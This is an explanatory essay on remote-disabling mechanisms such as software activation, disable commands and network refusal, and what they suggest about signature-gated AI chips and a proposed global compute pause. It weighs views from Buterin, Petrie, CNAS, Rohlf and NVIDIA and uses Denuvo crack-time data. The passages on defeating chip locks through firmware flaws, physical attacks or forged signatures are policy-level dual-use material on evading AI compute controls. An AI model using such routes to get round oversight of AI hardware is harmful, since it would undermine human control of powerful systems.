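# Remote disabling of commercial equipment in practice, and what it shows about signature-gated AI chips

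## What remote disabling is, and the proposal to apply it to AI chips

Remote disabling means making equipment unusable, or less usable, from a distance after its maker has sold it or handed it over. Software companies do it to copies without a valid licence, tractor makers can do it to looted machines, the Starlink satellite network can refuse service to a terminal, and mobile operators block phones reported stolen. Some people want a similar lock on AI chips, the specialised processors used to train and run AI models. A signature-gated chip would work only while it held a recent, valid digital signature from named authorities, so they could disable it by no longer signing.

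Nobody has run such a scheme, so the closest we have to evidence is the remote locks already in use, which follow four basic designs.

### The four designs

An activation check usually happens once, at installation. Microsoft's *Plan for volume activation* describes how this works for Windows. The user types in the product key that came with the purchased copy, and the computer sends it to a Microsoft server, possibly with the software version, the IP address and some information about the device. The server confirms that the key is valid and that Microsoft has not revoked it, and activation then ties the key to that installation. Companies can buy keys that work for a preset number of computers, and a computer with no network connection can activate by telephone. Once the check succeeds, the product needs nothing more from the maker, and the maker can no longer control it.

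A periodic check-in repeats the test, and the authorisation runs out if the test does not succeed in time. Microsoft's *Key Management Services (KMS) activation planning* describes a system that many organisations use to activate Windows through a server on their own network. Each activation lasts 180 days. The computer tries to renew it every seven days, and each success restarts the 180 days, so a computer makes about 25 failed attempts before its activation lapses. The subscription versions of Word and Excel have a shorter limit. According to Microsoft, the computer contacts the licensing service every day or at each sign-in, and must reach it at least once every 30 days. A device's grace period is the time it keeps working after a missed check-in. Microsoft offers customers who work offline a period of 180 days, with a warning when 15 remain.

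A designer can make a lock fail closed, so that the equipment stops if no authorisation arrives before the grace period ends, or fail open, so that it continues to work. Some software does something in between. Word and Excel enter what Microsoft calls reduced functionality mode, in which people can view and print their documents but cannot edit them or create new ones. The effects of lapsed volume activation can be milder still. According to Microsoft's *Step 1*, a guide to choosing activation methods, the user sees a notification and the computer records the event in a log.

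With a disable command, equipment works by default until someone orders a particular device to stop. Bobcat, which makes small loaders and excavators, sells this as protection against theft. The owner logs in to a website or app, selects one machine and sends the command. An engine that is off will then not start. An engine that is running slows to a near standstill, as Roth reported in *Bobcat Launches New Machine IQ Telematics Enhancements with Remote Engine Disable/Enable*. The feature works only on connected and compatible machines. Only accounts with administrator rights can send the command, and the system logs each use. The design is fail-open, since a machine that receives no command keeps running. The controller therefore needs a working link to the machine when he wants to stop it, whereas the controller of a fail-closed check-in only has to send nothing.

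In network refusal, the network denies service to a device without changing the device itself. The device identifies itself when it tries to connect, and the network checks that identity against a list. A phone's identity is its IMEI, a number specific to the handset. The list can be a blacklist, which names the devices to refuse, or a whitelist, which names the only devices to accept. An unlisted device gets service under a blacklist but not under a whitelist, so the choice between fail-open and fail-closed applies here too. The effect of refusal depends on how much the device needs the network. A phone without service can still take photographs, but a satellite terminal without service is nearly useless.

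| Design | Enforcement point | What happens when no message arrives | Can the controller single out one device? | What an owner holding the device controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation check | The device, after an answer from the maker's server | Before activation, the product stays locked or limited; afterwards it keeps working | Yes, but only at activation | The device, and all use of it after activation |
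| Periodic check-in | The device, which needs renewals from a server | The product works through its grace period, then stops, loses functions or shows a warning | Yes, if each device or user has a separate authorisation | The device, including the part that enforces the lock, but usually not the source of renewals |
| Disable command | The device, on an order from the maker's or owner's system | The device keeps working | Yes | The device, including the receiver that the order has to reach |
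| Network refusal | The network | The device has no service, but its other functions still work | Yes, by its identity number | The device, but no part of the network |

Products often mix these designs. If an employer removes the licence of someone who has left, that person's copies of Word and Excel go into reduced functionality mode, so a periodic check-in has the same effect as a disable command. The last column of the table matters most for circumvention. In the first three designs, the lock acts inside an object that the user holds and can work on in private. A signature-gated chip, which uses a periodic check-in with a strict fail-closed rule, shares that weakness.

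### Buterin's proposal

The best-known version of the idea comes from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, who uses "d/acc" to mean speeding up technologies that favour defence and spread power widely. The objection he found most compelling came from people working on AI safety, who argued that if very powerful AI is only a few years away, building good defences is too slow and somebody also has to slow the dangerous work down. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, answered with two strategies. He would start with legal liability for harm. If he became convinced that the world needed something more forceful, he would want the ability to cut worldwide computing power by roughly 90 to 99 percent for one to two years at a critical period, to buy time to prepare.

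He mentions simpler measures, such as registering hardware and verifying its location, and then describes a more advanced one. Makers of industrial-scale AI hardware would build in a trusted chip that lets the machine keep running only if it receives signatures from all three of a set of major international bodies each week. At least one of the three would have to have no military affiliation. He does not name the bodies or specify a grace period beyond the week.

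A digital signature is a short piece of data computed from a message and a secret number, the private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature fits the message and came from the holder of the private key, but cannot use the public key to sign messages. A chip can therefore store the authorities' public keys and verify their signatures without containing any secret that would let its owner forge one.

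Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes how a chip might do this. The regulator signs a licence, a small file that states a serial number, which chip the licence is for, and how many clock cycles (the ticks that pace a processor) that chip may run. When the chip starts up, it looks for a licence and checks that the device number matches its own, the serial number is higher than that of any licence it has used before, the allowance is a sensible figure, and the signature is valid under the regulator's public key, which is stored in the chip's built-in software. If any check fails, the chip does not compute. If all pass, it records the licence as used, adds the allowance to a meter, and counts down as it works. At zero it halts and looks for another licence. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles, which is six to eight days of continuous running at 1.5 to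 2 gigahertz, close to Buterin's week.

Researchers call these designs offline licensing, because a licence can reach the chip by any route and the chip needs no live connection to the regulator. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes the licences as temporary passwords that allow a set amount of computation, after which the chip shuts down or runs at reduced capacity. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes offline licensing in a global "Compute Pause Button", along with chip registries and export controls.

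Buterin's proposal differs from all of this on one point, which he regards as a main attraction. Petrie's licence names a single chip, so a regulator can renew one company's chips and let another's lapse. Buterin's signatures would be "device-independent", meaning that the signed message would not name a chip. It would presumably contain a date or week number, since otherwise an old signature would work for ever, but it would be the same for every machine. Anybody who received the three signatures could copy them to any other machine, where they would work equally well. Each week, the signing bodies could therefore authorise either all the chips or none.

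The bodies could still give the signatures privately to a favoured user who had reason to keep them secret. Buterin's optional remedy is for the chip to also require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures have appeared on a blockchain, a public ledger that anyone can read. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic proof that reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement it proves. Any signatures that allowed one chip to run would then be available for others to find and use.

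Buterin prefers this to a law that orders companies to shut down, because a legal order can exempt the armed forces, which he considers the most likely source of an AI disaster. A chip that accepts only universal signatures makes exemptions hard. He also expects limits on hardware to stay effective longer than rules based on training cost, which cheaper methods had already begun to undermine, and he thinks the nuisance of going online every week would discourage governments from extending the scheme to consumer devices. He concedes that it is a stopgap, since what takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later. In December 2025, when Senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt to data-centre construction, Buterin again recommended a pause button that could remove 90 to 99 percent of computing power, as Basu reported in *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’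 Call To Pause AI Data Centres*. By November 2026 he had moved closer to Sanders. Frances (2026), in *Crypto Bubble Check*, quotes him as calling a slowdown in building ever larger computing capacity "quite net good".

Under a three-out-of-three rule, any one body can stop every gated chip in the world, by decision or by mistake, and Buterin does not work through the consequences. Suppose, for illustration, that each body independently fails to deliver its signature in one week out of a thousand. The chips would then stop in about three weeks out of a thousand, giving a 14 percent chance of at least one worldwide stoppage in a year. Petrie suggests that two regulators out of three might be enough to sign a licence. With the same failure rate, that rule lowers the yearly chance to about 0.016 percent, but it also lets two bodies keep the chips running against the will of the third. Whatever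 the number of bodies, requiring fewer signatures makes accidental stoppages less likely but makes it harder to pause the chips deliberately.

The 90 to 99 percent target allows one to ten percent of the world's computing power to come from consumer hardware, industrial chips made before the requirement, and gated chips whose locks have been defeated. Older chips alone could use up that allowance for years, because Buterin's lock goes into new hardware. Petrie thought a software update might reach chips already in use within a year, but with weaker protection against physical tampering.

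The signatures could also fail. According to The Block's *Don't rush anything* (2026), Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation warned in October 2026 that someone might break ECDSA, a widely used signature scheme, before quantum computers can, and in the worst case within months. Buterin named AI-accelerated mathematics as a key reason. He also saw a good chance that schemes based on lattices, a different branch of mathematics, would lose much of their security over the next two years, and he recommended signatures based on hash functions where possible. Anyone who could forge the three signatures could keep the chips running during a pause, so a lock meant to last the life of a chip needs either a very conservative signature scheme or a safe way to replace the scheme.

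### Three outcomes, and what it takes to count them

A lock can go wrong in three ways. Circumvention is use of the equipment by someone the lock was meant to stop, such as a thief who gets a disabled machine working. Misuse is deliberate disabling for a purpose the user never accepted, or by someone not entitled to do it. Accidental disabling is unintended loss of use caused by a fault, an outage, an expired credential or a wrong entry in a list. On a signature-gated chip, circumvention would mean computing without valid signatures. Misuse would mean that a signing body withheld its signature for a purpose outside the agreement. A lost key or a failed server at a signing body could cause accidental disabling.

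Whether remotely disabling a machine is misuse depends on the terms the user accepted. Bobcat notes that dealers can stop a rented machine remotely when the customer does not meet the rental terms. If the contract provides for that, the dealer is using the lock as both sides agreed. Stopping the machine to win an unrelated dispute would be misuse, even though the command and its effect on the engine are the same. Deciding whether a case is misuse therefore requires some knowledge of the contract and the motive, and public accounts often give little detail about either.

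The rate of remote disabling is the number of events divided by the number of devices exposed, preferably multiplied by the time of exposure to give device-hours or device-years. If a faulty update disables 500 machines in one year, the rate is one in 100 for a fleet of 50,000 but one in 100,000 for a fleet of 50 million. Most owners could reasonably ignore the lower risk.

The right denominator also depends on the outcome. For accidental disabling, it is all the equipment in legitimate use. For circumvention, it is only the equipment that somebody tried to use against the lock, so a million tractors that nobody tried to steal are no evidence of how well the lock resists thieves. For misuse, the number of controllers may matter more than the number of devices, since one decision can affect a whole fleet. This is especially true of Buterin's scheme, in which one missing signature would stop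 every gated chip at once. Even if the average loss per chip were low, there could be a small chance each year of losing all of them together.

News reports seldom say how many systems were in use and for how long, and they favour dramatic cases. Reporters cover a tractor disabled in a war zone, but not ten thousand successful licence renewals or a thief who gives up. Press accounts can therefore show that something is possible and how it happened, but not how common it is. Counting the stories on each side would mostly measure what editors found interesting. An absence of reports is also weak evidence. If a kind of system has run for 100 system-years without a known case of misuse, the true rate could still be up to about 3 percent a year (by the usual 95 percent rule of thumb, three divided by the exposure), even assuming that every case would have come to light.

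The companies probably have better figures. Bobcat's system logs each remote shutdown in the machine's history, and Microsoft's licensing service tracks licensed users and how many computers they have the software on.

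## Three views of what the record shows

The public record of remote disabling consists mostly of individual cases, and people draw different conclusions from them. Supporters of chip locks think remote disabling is ordinary and works well enough to build on. Many security researchers think that whoever holds a locked device will eventually break the lock, so a lock only delays them. Opponents of kill switches think the switch itself is the danger, because someone will eventually use it, whether that is its holder, a government or a thief. The last two views are compatible.

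### Locks are ordinary and work well enough

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, makes the fullest case for chip locks. According to the paper, AMD, Apple, Intel and NVIDIA already ship many of the features a lock would need. Security hardware in the iPhone prevents owners from installing unauthorised apps. Google uses such hardware to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, and many online games depend on a security chip in the player's computer to prevent cheating.

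CNAS would put a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would check that the chip had valid, up-to-date firmware (its built-in software) and, where the rules required one, a current operating licence. It would block the chip if either check failed. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licence periodically. CNAS compares this to the product licences that unlock paid software, and notes that some companies already use similar hardware licences commercially.

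Other precedents involve processors. LWN, a news site about Linux, reported that Intel planned processors with features that customers unlock by buying a licence. *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, a call for grant applications, cites the limits on cryptocurrency mining that NVIDIA introduced in 2021, alongside the iPhone's restrictions on apps. Petrie expects a licence check to be simpler to build than the mining limits, because the chip would not have to identify what kind of task it was running. He roughly estimated three months for a first version in firmware and six for a more robust one.

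These precedents show that companies can build such checks and that customers will still buy the products. They are weaker evidence that a check can withstand an owner who wants to defeat it. Many iPhone owners are glad that their phone rejects tampered software, and a data-centre operator wants to know if someone has compromised its chips, but a smuggler who has bought a locked AI chip wants to remove the lock.

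Supporters concede much of this. CNAS says that companies do not usually design the commercial versions to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. It estimates that adequate hardware security would take leading firms between 18 months and four years, and it recommends proceeding in stages. Firmware licences could come first, as an extra precaution on chips already bound for places where smuggling is likely. Chipmakers could then make chips tamper-evident, so that inspectors could see whether anyone had interfered with them, and later harden them enough to reduce the need for inspections.

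The more recent proposals contain similar admissions. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, which Petrie co-wrote, treats offline licensing as a tool for the future and strong protection against tampering as essential. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends periodic authorisation of AI chips, but says firmware features are "not intended to achieve perfect security". It presents them as a supplement to export controls, meant to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work. Buterin admits that his hardware pause has "holes" and would use random inspections to check for cheating.

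Their claim that locks work "well enough" is therefore about the cost of breaking them. Petrie, citing a RAND working paper by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, says designers should worry most about attacks that are cheap to repeat on thousands of chips. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of chips, so a laboratory gains little from unlocking one chip through slow work with expensive equipment.

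Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, concedes that his earlier firmware design could be vulnerable to a sophisticated physical attack on a single point of failure. He proposes instead to spread thousands of small "security blocks" through the chip, each of which performs a simple but necessary part of the chip's work only if it has recent authorisation. Attackers usually need to find just one weakness in a computer system, but Petrie thinks they would have to defeat nearly all of these blocks without damaging the chip. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about half a percent of the 80 billion transistors in a chip like NVIDIA's H100.

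Petrie mainly considers a secret, non-state project with a billion-dollar budget that wants to unlock more than 10,000 chips. If it spent the whole budget on unlocking 10,000, it could spend $100,000 on each, probably more than the chip cost to buy. Stopping such a project is a demanding standard, and Petrie treats a state that openly tries to unlock chips in its possession as an even harder case.

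The American supporters mostly want to make export controls easier to enforce and less damaging to American companies. Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a policy research organisation, refer in their subtitle to technical solutions that would exempt chips from those controls. According to the abstract, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, they analyse which policy objectives chip locks could support, what threats the locks would face and how to protect them. In return for the locks, Washington would permit sales it would otherwise ban, because it could be more confident that the chips would not work for the wrong customer. CNAS fears that broad controls will drive other countries to build supply chains without American firms, and Petrie thinks the prospect of extra sales might persuade chip makers to install the lock.

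Buterin, by contrast, wants any limit to bind everyone equally, and objects that export controls rest on a philosophy of "we trust our side, but not the other side". He also thinks that the ability to pause would do developers little harm until a crisis came. That is true only if nobody misuses the lock and it does not fail by accident.

### A lock only buys delay

Critics of DRM, the technology that restricts copying of films, games and other works, have long pointed out that the lock has to work in the hands of the person it is meant to stop. A player that can show a film to its owner must contain whatever it needs to decode the film, and the owner can study the player for as long as he likes. A signature-gated chip has one advantage, since it holds no secret its owner could use to forge a licence. But he does not need to forge one if he can make the chip run without it.

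Three months after the CNAS and RAND papers appeared, the security researcher Chris Rohlf responded directly to both and applied this argument to AI chips. Rohlf (2024) describes chip locks as "conceptually very similar" to DRM in their design, enforcement and implementation. A state can buy or smuggle many copies of a chip and experiment on them, and he thinks such an attacker can usually overcome the physical protections. Putting the lock in software is cheaper and more flexible, but the secure areas of existing processors have often had the same sorts of flaws as other software. A state could study the firmware, and could also try to steal the source code or break into the computers of the engineers who wrote it.

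Rohlf agrees with CNAS that the iPhone's security hardware, which CNAS had cited as an example of success, has largely held up in recent years. But he thinks anyone who wanted to defeat an export-control lock would invest far more than people have spent on unlocking iPhones. He advises assuming that an adversary will find and exploit any flaw. Flaws are also harder to fix than in ordinary software, because the maker has to repair a device that its adversary holds.

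The next most important factor is how the cost of an attack grows with the number of chips. A single attack is enough if one flaw opens every chip, but if each chip requires separate work with special equipment, the cost rises in proportion. Rohlf regards this proportional cost as the least a designer should aim for. The lock also does nothing if the adversary can get equally powerful chips without one, and Rohlf mentions reports that China would start 18 or more semiconductor projects in 2024. He concludes that a chip lock must be close to perfect to have long-term value.

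Other researchers support the first step. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) states that trusted execution environments, the protected areas of a processor on which many proposed chip locks would depend, are not secure against physical attacks. Users must therefore trust both the manufacturer and anyone with physical access to the hardware. The paper is a research agenda for better hardware for blockchain applications, whose designers prefer to trust nobody, so its writers have some reason to stress the weaknesses of what exists. But CNAS says much the same about commercial hardware. Rohlf has a leaning too, since he is sceptical that larger AI models are more dangerous and so sees less to gain from controlling the chips.

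Petrie's security blocks are meant to answer Rohlf's point about scale by making every chip take a lot of effort to unlock. This works only if each block takes the attacker fresh effort. A design mistake would be in every copy of a block, so Petrie recommends putting several different kinds of block on each chip. CNAS's security module could partly solve the problem of repairs by keeping a chip from running until the owner installs the corrected firmware, but this does not help if somebody has already defeated the chip's lock. Petrie notes a related weakness in his own firmware design. If the maker releases one flawed version, people can exploit it indefinitely on chips that have not been updated since.

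How long a lock must hold depends on its purpose. For export controls, the delay is measured from when a smuggler gets the chip, and several years is mostly enough because newer chips will have overtaken it by then. Buterin wants a pause of only one to two years, but owners would have the chips long before it began. If a chip goes on sale in 2028 and the authorities stop signing in 2031, anyone who expected a pause has had three years to develop a way around the lock in private. They would have no reason to use it while valid signatures were freely available. Inspectors can find an altered chip but not a method that someone is saving for later, so Buterin would learn how many locks still worked only once the pause began.

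### The switch is the danger

In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA over "backdoor security risks" in the H20, an AI chip NVIDIA had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export controls. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the regulator cited claims by American experts that the chips could reveal users' locations or be disabled remotely. PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor* reported that the summons followed Washington's decision to lift its restrictions on the H20. The regulator also demanded documents about the alleged backdoor, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor "Kill Switch" in AI Chips*.

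NVIDIA denied the accusation, and its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., then argued against kill switches in general in the company's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025). He wrote that NVIDIA's GPUs (its graphics and AI processors) "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", which he said would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". GamingOnLinux's *NVIDIA say no to adding backdoors and killswitches in their GPUs* (2025) quoted the second phrase with approval and added that the British government should take note. Reber listed CT scanners, air-traffic radar, city traffic systems, self-driving cars and casino machines among the chips' uses. A person who gained control of a general switch could therefore stop far more than AI training.

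His historical example is the Clipper chip, a 1990s American government design for encrypting phone calls under which government agencies would have held copies of the keys. The worry is that once a product gives the authorities a way in, its safety depends on them being honest and careful for as long as the product is in use. People can share this view without believing that the present holder of the switch is malicious, because the holder might change or a thief might take control of it.

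Reber objects in particular to controls that work "without user knowledge and consent". CNAS also rejects secret monitoring and insecure back doors, and its operating licence would be a published condition of using the chip, so part of the disagreement is over terminology. Disclosing the switch answers the complaint about secrecy, but it does not stop anyone from stealing the keys or a government from using them for a new purpose.

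Both parties to the H20 affair had interests at stake. NVIDIA sells to customers in countries that distrust the US government, and a chip that American officials could disable would be hard to sell to them. CSIS expects that as more people associate American chips with built-in enforcement, rivals from countries such as France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel will have more opportunities, even if their products are no better. NVIDIA accepts some limits on buyers, such as its own restrictions on mining, but those did not give outsiders the power to disable a chip. China's regulator represents a government that wants its own chip industry and would be an obvious target of an American lock. Its accusation rests on what American experts said was possible, and NVIDIA denies it. The affair is therefore evidence that the mere suspicion of a remote off switch is damaging, but not that the H20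 contains one.

Right-to-repair campaigners distrust remote locks for a different reason. They want owners and independent mechanics to be able to fix equipment without the maker's permission, and they object that a maker can use software locks to steer customers to its own dealers or to end the life of a product that still works. Independent repair shops and equipment makers both have money at stake. LWN had a similar doubt about Intel's licences, which might let Intel earn revenue from a processor indefinitely but offered customers a less clear benefit. In the extreme case, which LWN thought Intel would presumably avoid, a new processor might do almost nothing until its owner bought more licences.

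This objection is strongest on the question of who would hold the switch, which is also where the proposals are least developed. CNAS suggests the manufacturer or a regulator, while *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests the company that provides the computing power. Petrie's 2024 paper leaves the choice open but says it should probably not be the chip makers, because they have a conflict of interest, and his 2025 paper treats the question as out of scope. Buterin wants three international bodies to hold it. These holders would face quite different temptations, so no general record of misuse can apply equally to all of them.

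Supporters have some answers. Petrie accepts that a lock must not become a way to block legitimate use, and says that an attacker who destroyed every copy of the signing keys would disable the chips permanently. He would store backups in several places, require several independent parties to cooperate to use the keys, and give different batches of chips different keys so that one theft could not affect them all. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes an open-source design that outsiders could audit. That would help a Chinese buyer who suspected a hidden switch, provided he could also check that his chips matched the published design.

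Some advocates of controls on AI chips do not call for a kill switch. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund supports an American bill on verifying the location of chips. It quotes the bill's text to show that the bill must not be read as requiring a kill switch, and says that it does not want one either. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) is about checking whether countries follow agreed rules, which in principle gives nobody the power to stop a chip. A December 2024 CNAS paper acknowledged that hardware controls can be desirable or undesirable, citing Apple's security module as a good example and an infamous design by the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, as a bad one.

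### Where they disagree, and what would change their minds

The three sides disagree on questions of fact: how long locks hold, who misuses them, how often they fail by accident, and whether any of the answers apply to AI chips.

Supporters should lose confidence if locks on goods that people badly want usually fail within months, and if one success then makes all the other units cheap to unlock. Rohlf and those who agree with him should reconsider if some locks have lasted years against well-funded, highly motivated attackers, or if each unit remained expensive to unlock after the first. How long locks hold matters less to opponents of kill switches. But their case would be stronger if criminals defeated a lock quickly while honest owners remained subject to it, because the lock would then carry the risks of a switch without much of the benefit.

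Misuse is the central question for those opponents, so a long record in which makers, governments and insiders held such switches and hardly ever abused them should change their minds. The record would have to be very long, because even 100 system-years without a known case are consistent with a misuse rate of up to 3 percent a year. Buterin's three bodies would accumulate 30 controller-years in a decade. If each had a 3 percent chance of misusing its signature in any year, and their decisions were independent, the chance that at least one would do so in that decade is about 60 percent. Getting this below 5 percent, with the same statistical confidence, would take a clean record of roughly 1,750 controller-years. Supporters should be troubled by repeated cases in which respectable controllers with a contract and a reputation to protect disabled equipment for purposes their customers had never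 accepted.

Accidents get the least attention in the proposals, although they might matter most to ordinary users. Petrie would handle broken connections by issuing licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers as backups. The length of outages therefore matters more than their number. If licensing systems usually recover within hours, a week's allowance would cover nearly all failures, and supporters could fairly call the risk small. The risk would not be small if some outages last for weeks, or if operators notice an expired credential only when devices stop.

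Two features of Petrie's 2025 design make accidents more of a concern. Each block's allowance starts at zero when the chip is switched on, so a data centre that lost power would need new licences immediately, however many days remained on the old ones. The design also uses many redundant blocks to make attacks harder, but the owner needs almost all of them to work. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of being wrongly disabled in a given year, a chip with 10,000 blocks would have about a 1 percent chance of containing at least one such block.

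The rest of the debate depends partly on whether the evidence applies to AI chips, and each side cites precedents that suit it. CNAS points to iPhones, Rohlf to DRM and NVIDIA to the Clipper chip. Rohlf argues that the iPhone's success would not carry over, because a much richer attacker would want to unlock AI chips. His DRM comparison also has a weakness, since anyone can copy an unlocked game for free, while someone who has unlocked one chip may have to start again on the next. Data on how the cost of defeating locks on physical equipment has changed from the first unit to the thousandth would do most to settle the disagreement between CNAS and Rohlf. NVIDIA and the Chinese regulator are more concerned with who controls the switch. For them, a tractor maker disabling stolen machines to protect its sales is little evidence of what a government would do with a switch over a rival's computers.

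## Games and office software: how long copy locks hold

The largest body of evidence on circumvention comes from software copy locks. Millions of people want free games and office programs, and those who break the locks usually publish the result immediately, so outsiders can tell when a lock was broken. The most useful records concern Denuvo, a lock that an Austrian firm launched in 2014 and many large PC game publishers have since adopted.

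### Where each lock acts

The activation lock on an ordinary copy of Windows runs on the customer's own computer, and Microsoft's server is not involved after it approves the key.

Denuvo also acts inside the customer's computer, but it does much more. According to Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM*, it ties a game to the hardware, limits the number of activations, periodically contacts Denuvo's servers and keeps verifying the hardware during play. Defeating it took a rare combination of skill, persistence and free time, whereas someone with moderate skills could defeat the disc checks of older games in an afternoon.

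Always-online DRM moves part of the lock to the maker's server. The game has to stay connected to the server, even when the player is alone, and stops if it loses the connection. How much protection this gives depends on what the server does. If the server only confirms that the customer has a licence, the whole game is still on the customer's computer, including the code that makes it stop.

The critics' point about film players applies to any program that runs wholly on the owner's machine, because the owner already has everything needed to run it. If the maker keeps some of the working parts on its server, such as the software that runs an online match, the owner never receives them and would have to write a replacement or break into the maker's systems. This protection is stronger, but it makes paying customers depend on the server too.

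A signature-gated chip resembles a program that runs entirely on its owner's machine. A cloud customer, who has no physical access to the chips, is more like a player in an online match.

### Ubisoft's always-online games

In March 2010 the French publisher Ubisoft released two PC games, Assassin's Creed II and Silent Hunter 5, that required a constant connection to its servers. The games halted if they lost the connection, according to Shacknews' *Ubisoft DRM Issues Leave Games Temporarily Unplayable for Some*.

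Accounts differ on how soon somebody broke this lock. Infopackets' *Ubisoft DRM Causes Huge Headaches for Gamers* reported a crack within 24 hours. Ubisoft replied that the pirated copies were incomplete, according to Game Developer, a trade site. Both could be true if the early copies started but lacked part of the game. Neither account dates the first complete copy, so 24 hours is only the shortest time claimed.

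On Sunday 7 March, attackers flooded Ubisoft's servers with traffic, and buyers could not start their games. Ubisoft at first blamed exceptional demand. TechRadar's *Ubisoft apologises after DRM server fail* reported that the company apologised on Monday and said the attack had limited service from 2.30pm to 9.30pm Paris time. The trouble may have lasted longer. Yam's *Ubisoft Revive DRM Servers After DDoS Attack* put the login servers' partial recovery at 10pm and full recovery at 1am. This is closer to the outage of about ten hours that Martin (2010) reported in *Ubisoft's DRM servers go down, games unplayable*, while customers were complaining on Ubisoft's forums.

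Ubisoft said that 95 percent of players were unaffected, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing who counts as a player. People already in a game could keep playing, while those trying to start one got errors. If 100,000 people owned the games and 5,000 tried to log in that afternoon, Ubisoft could truthfully say that 95 percent were unaffected even if every login failed.

This was misuse rather than accidental disabling, because the attackers deliberately stopped other people's games and had no right to. They did not need Ubisoft's keys or access to its systems. If a fail-closed lock has no grace period, anyone who can block the server can switch off the product. A week-long licence, like those Petrie and Buterin propose, would have kept every customer's game working through the outage.

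### Volckmann's study of Denuvo

William Volckmann, an economist and mathematician at the University of North Carolina's Institute for Private Capital, studied how much money Denuvo saves publishers. His paper in *Entertainment Computing* covers 86 Denuvo games released on Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, between September 2014 and the end of 2022. Press accounts of the study agree on its outline but differ on some figures.

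Nobody can observe what a cracked game would have earned if its lock had held, so Volckmann treated the timing of cracks as random. He looked for characteristics that might explain why some games were cracked sooner, including price and user ratings (according to Heise's *Games*) and popularity and genre (according to TechSpot), and found none. If the timing is random, a game cracked in its third week should otherwise resemble one still uncracked at that age, so he can attribute the difference in their sales to the crack.

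Publishers rarely release sales figures, so he had to estimate sales too. According to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*, he combined new user reviews on Steam with average active players, using the player counts only for single-player games. Weekly revenue was about 19 percent lower once a crack was available.

How much a crack reduces a game's total revenue depends on when it appears, because most games sell best at the start. App2Top puts the loss at about 20 percent for a crack in release week, 5 percent for one after six weeks and almost nothing after 12 weeks. These figures are consistent with each other. If a crack costs 19 percent of revenue in each week after it appears, and a crack after six weeks costs 5 percent of the total, then roughly a quarter of a game's revenue comes after the sixth week. Mein-MMO's *20 Percent* agrees about cracks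 in release week and after 12 weeks, but describes the loss as minimal from 28 days onwards, which is hard to reconcile with 5 percent at six weeks.

Press reports of the averages are also inconsistent. TechSpot reports that Denuvo protected about 15 percent of total revenue across the sample, whereas Heise gives a mean loss of 15 percent and a median of 20 percent for cracked games over their first twelve weeks. The range of 15 to 20 percent is probably reliable, but it is less clear what it is a percentage of.

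Volckmann concluded that publishers have little reason to keep Denuvo for more than three months, since many players dislike it and late cracks cost publishers almost no revenue. Several publishers already remove it some months after release.

The study's main weakness is that it uses Steam reviews as a stand-in for sales. Someone who pirates a game cannot leave a Steam review, which helps, but buyers may also review less often as a game ages, or for reasons unconnected with the crack. The study also assumes that the timing of cracks is random, which could be wrong if, for example, careful publishers both install the lock better and market their games better. Every game in the sample had Denuvo, so the study compares broken locks with unbroken ones and cannot show how many customers stayed away because of the lock itself.

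### From crack times to a compute pause

For AI chips, how long the copy locks lasted matters more than the revenue estimates. According to Mein-MMO, a quarter of the locks had been broken after about seven weeks, half after five months, and three quarters after just over a year.

Those three points allow a rough estimate of the share still protected at other dates, if we assume that crackers broke a constant fraction of the remaining locks each week between one point and the next. Over the first seven weeks, the share fell from 100 to 75 percent. The weekly survival rate was therefore 0.75^(1/7), or 0.960, which means crackers broke about 4 percent of the remaining locks each week. After four weeks, about 85 percent would have been left (0.960^4). If we count five months as 21.7 weeks and "just over a year" as 55 weeks, the same calculation gives a weekly loss of 2.7 percent from week 7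 to week 21.7, and 2.1 percent from then to week 55.

| Weeks after release | Estimated share of titles still protected | Range the reported points allow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 75–100% |
| 4 | 85% | 75–100% |
| 12 | 65% | 50–75% |
| 52 | 27% | 25–50% |

The first two rows are the least certain, because the early cracks could have been bunched in the first few days or spread over seven weeks. The last row is more certain than its range suggests, because week 52 is close to when a quarter remained uncracked. With only 86 games, chance adds an error of about 10 percentage points either way in the lower two rows.

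If a publisher removes Denuvo from a game before anyone cracks it, nobody can know how long the lock would have lasted. A proper survival estimate stops counting the game on the date of removal. An estimate that kept counting it as protected would make the locks look stronger than they were.

By the publishers' standard this is a decent record. They need about 12 weeks, and roughly two thirds of the locks lasted that long. Buterin's pause needs one to two years. On the same curve 27 percent of the locks survive one year, and about 9 percent survive two if the weekly loss stays at 2.1 percent. (The rate was falling, so the true figure may be somewhat higher.)

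His target of cutting computing power by at least 90 percent makes the comparison less favorable to chip locks, because nine tenths of them would have to hold even if every chip in the world had one. The Denuvo curve drops below 90 percent in the third week. That calculation counts from the start of the pause, although owners would by then have had many of the chips for years.

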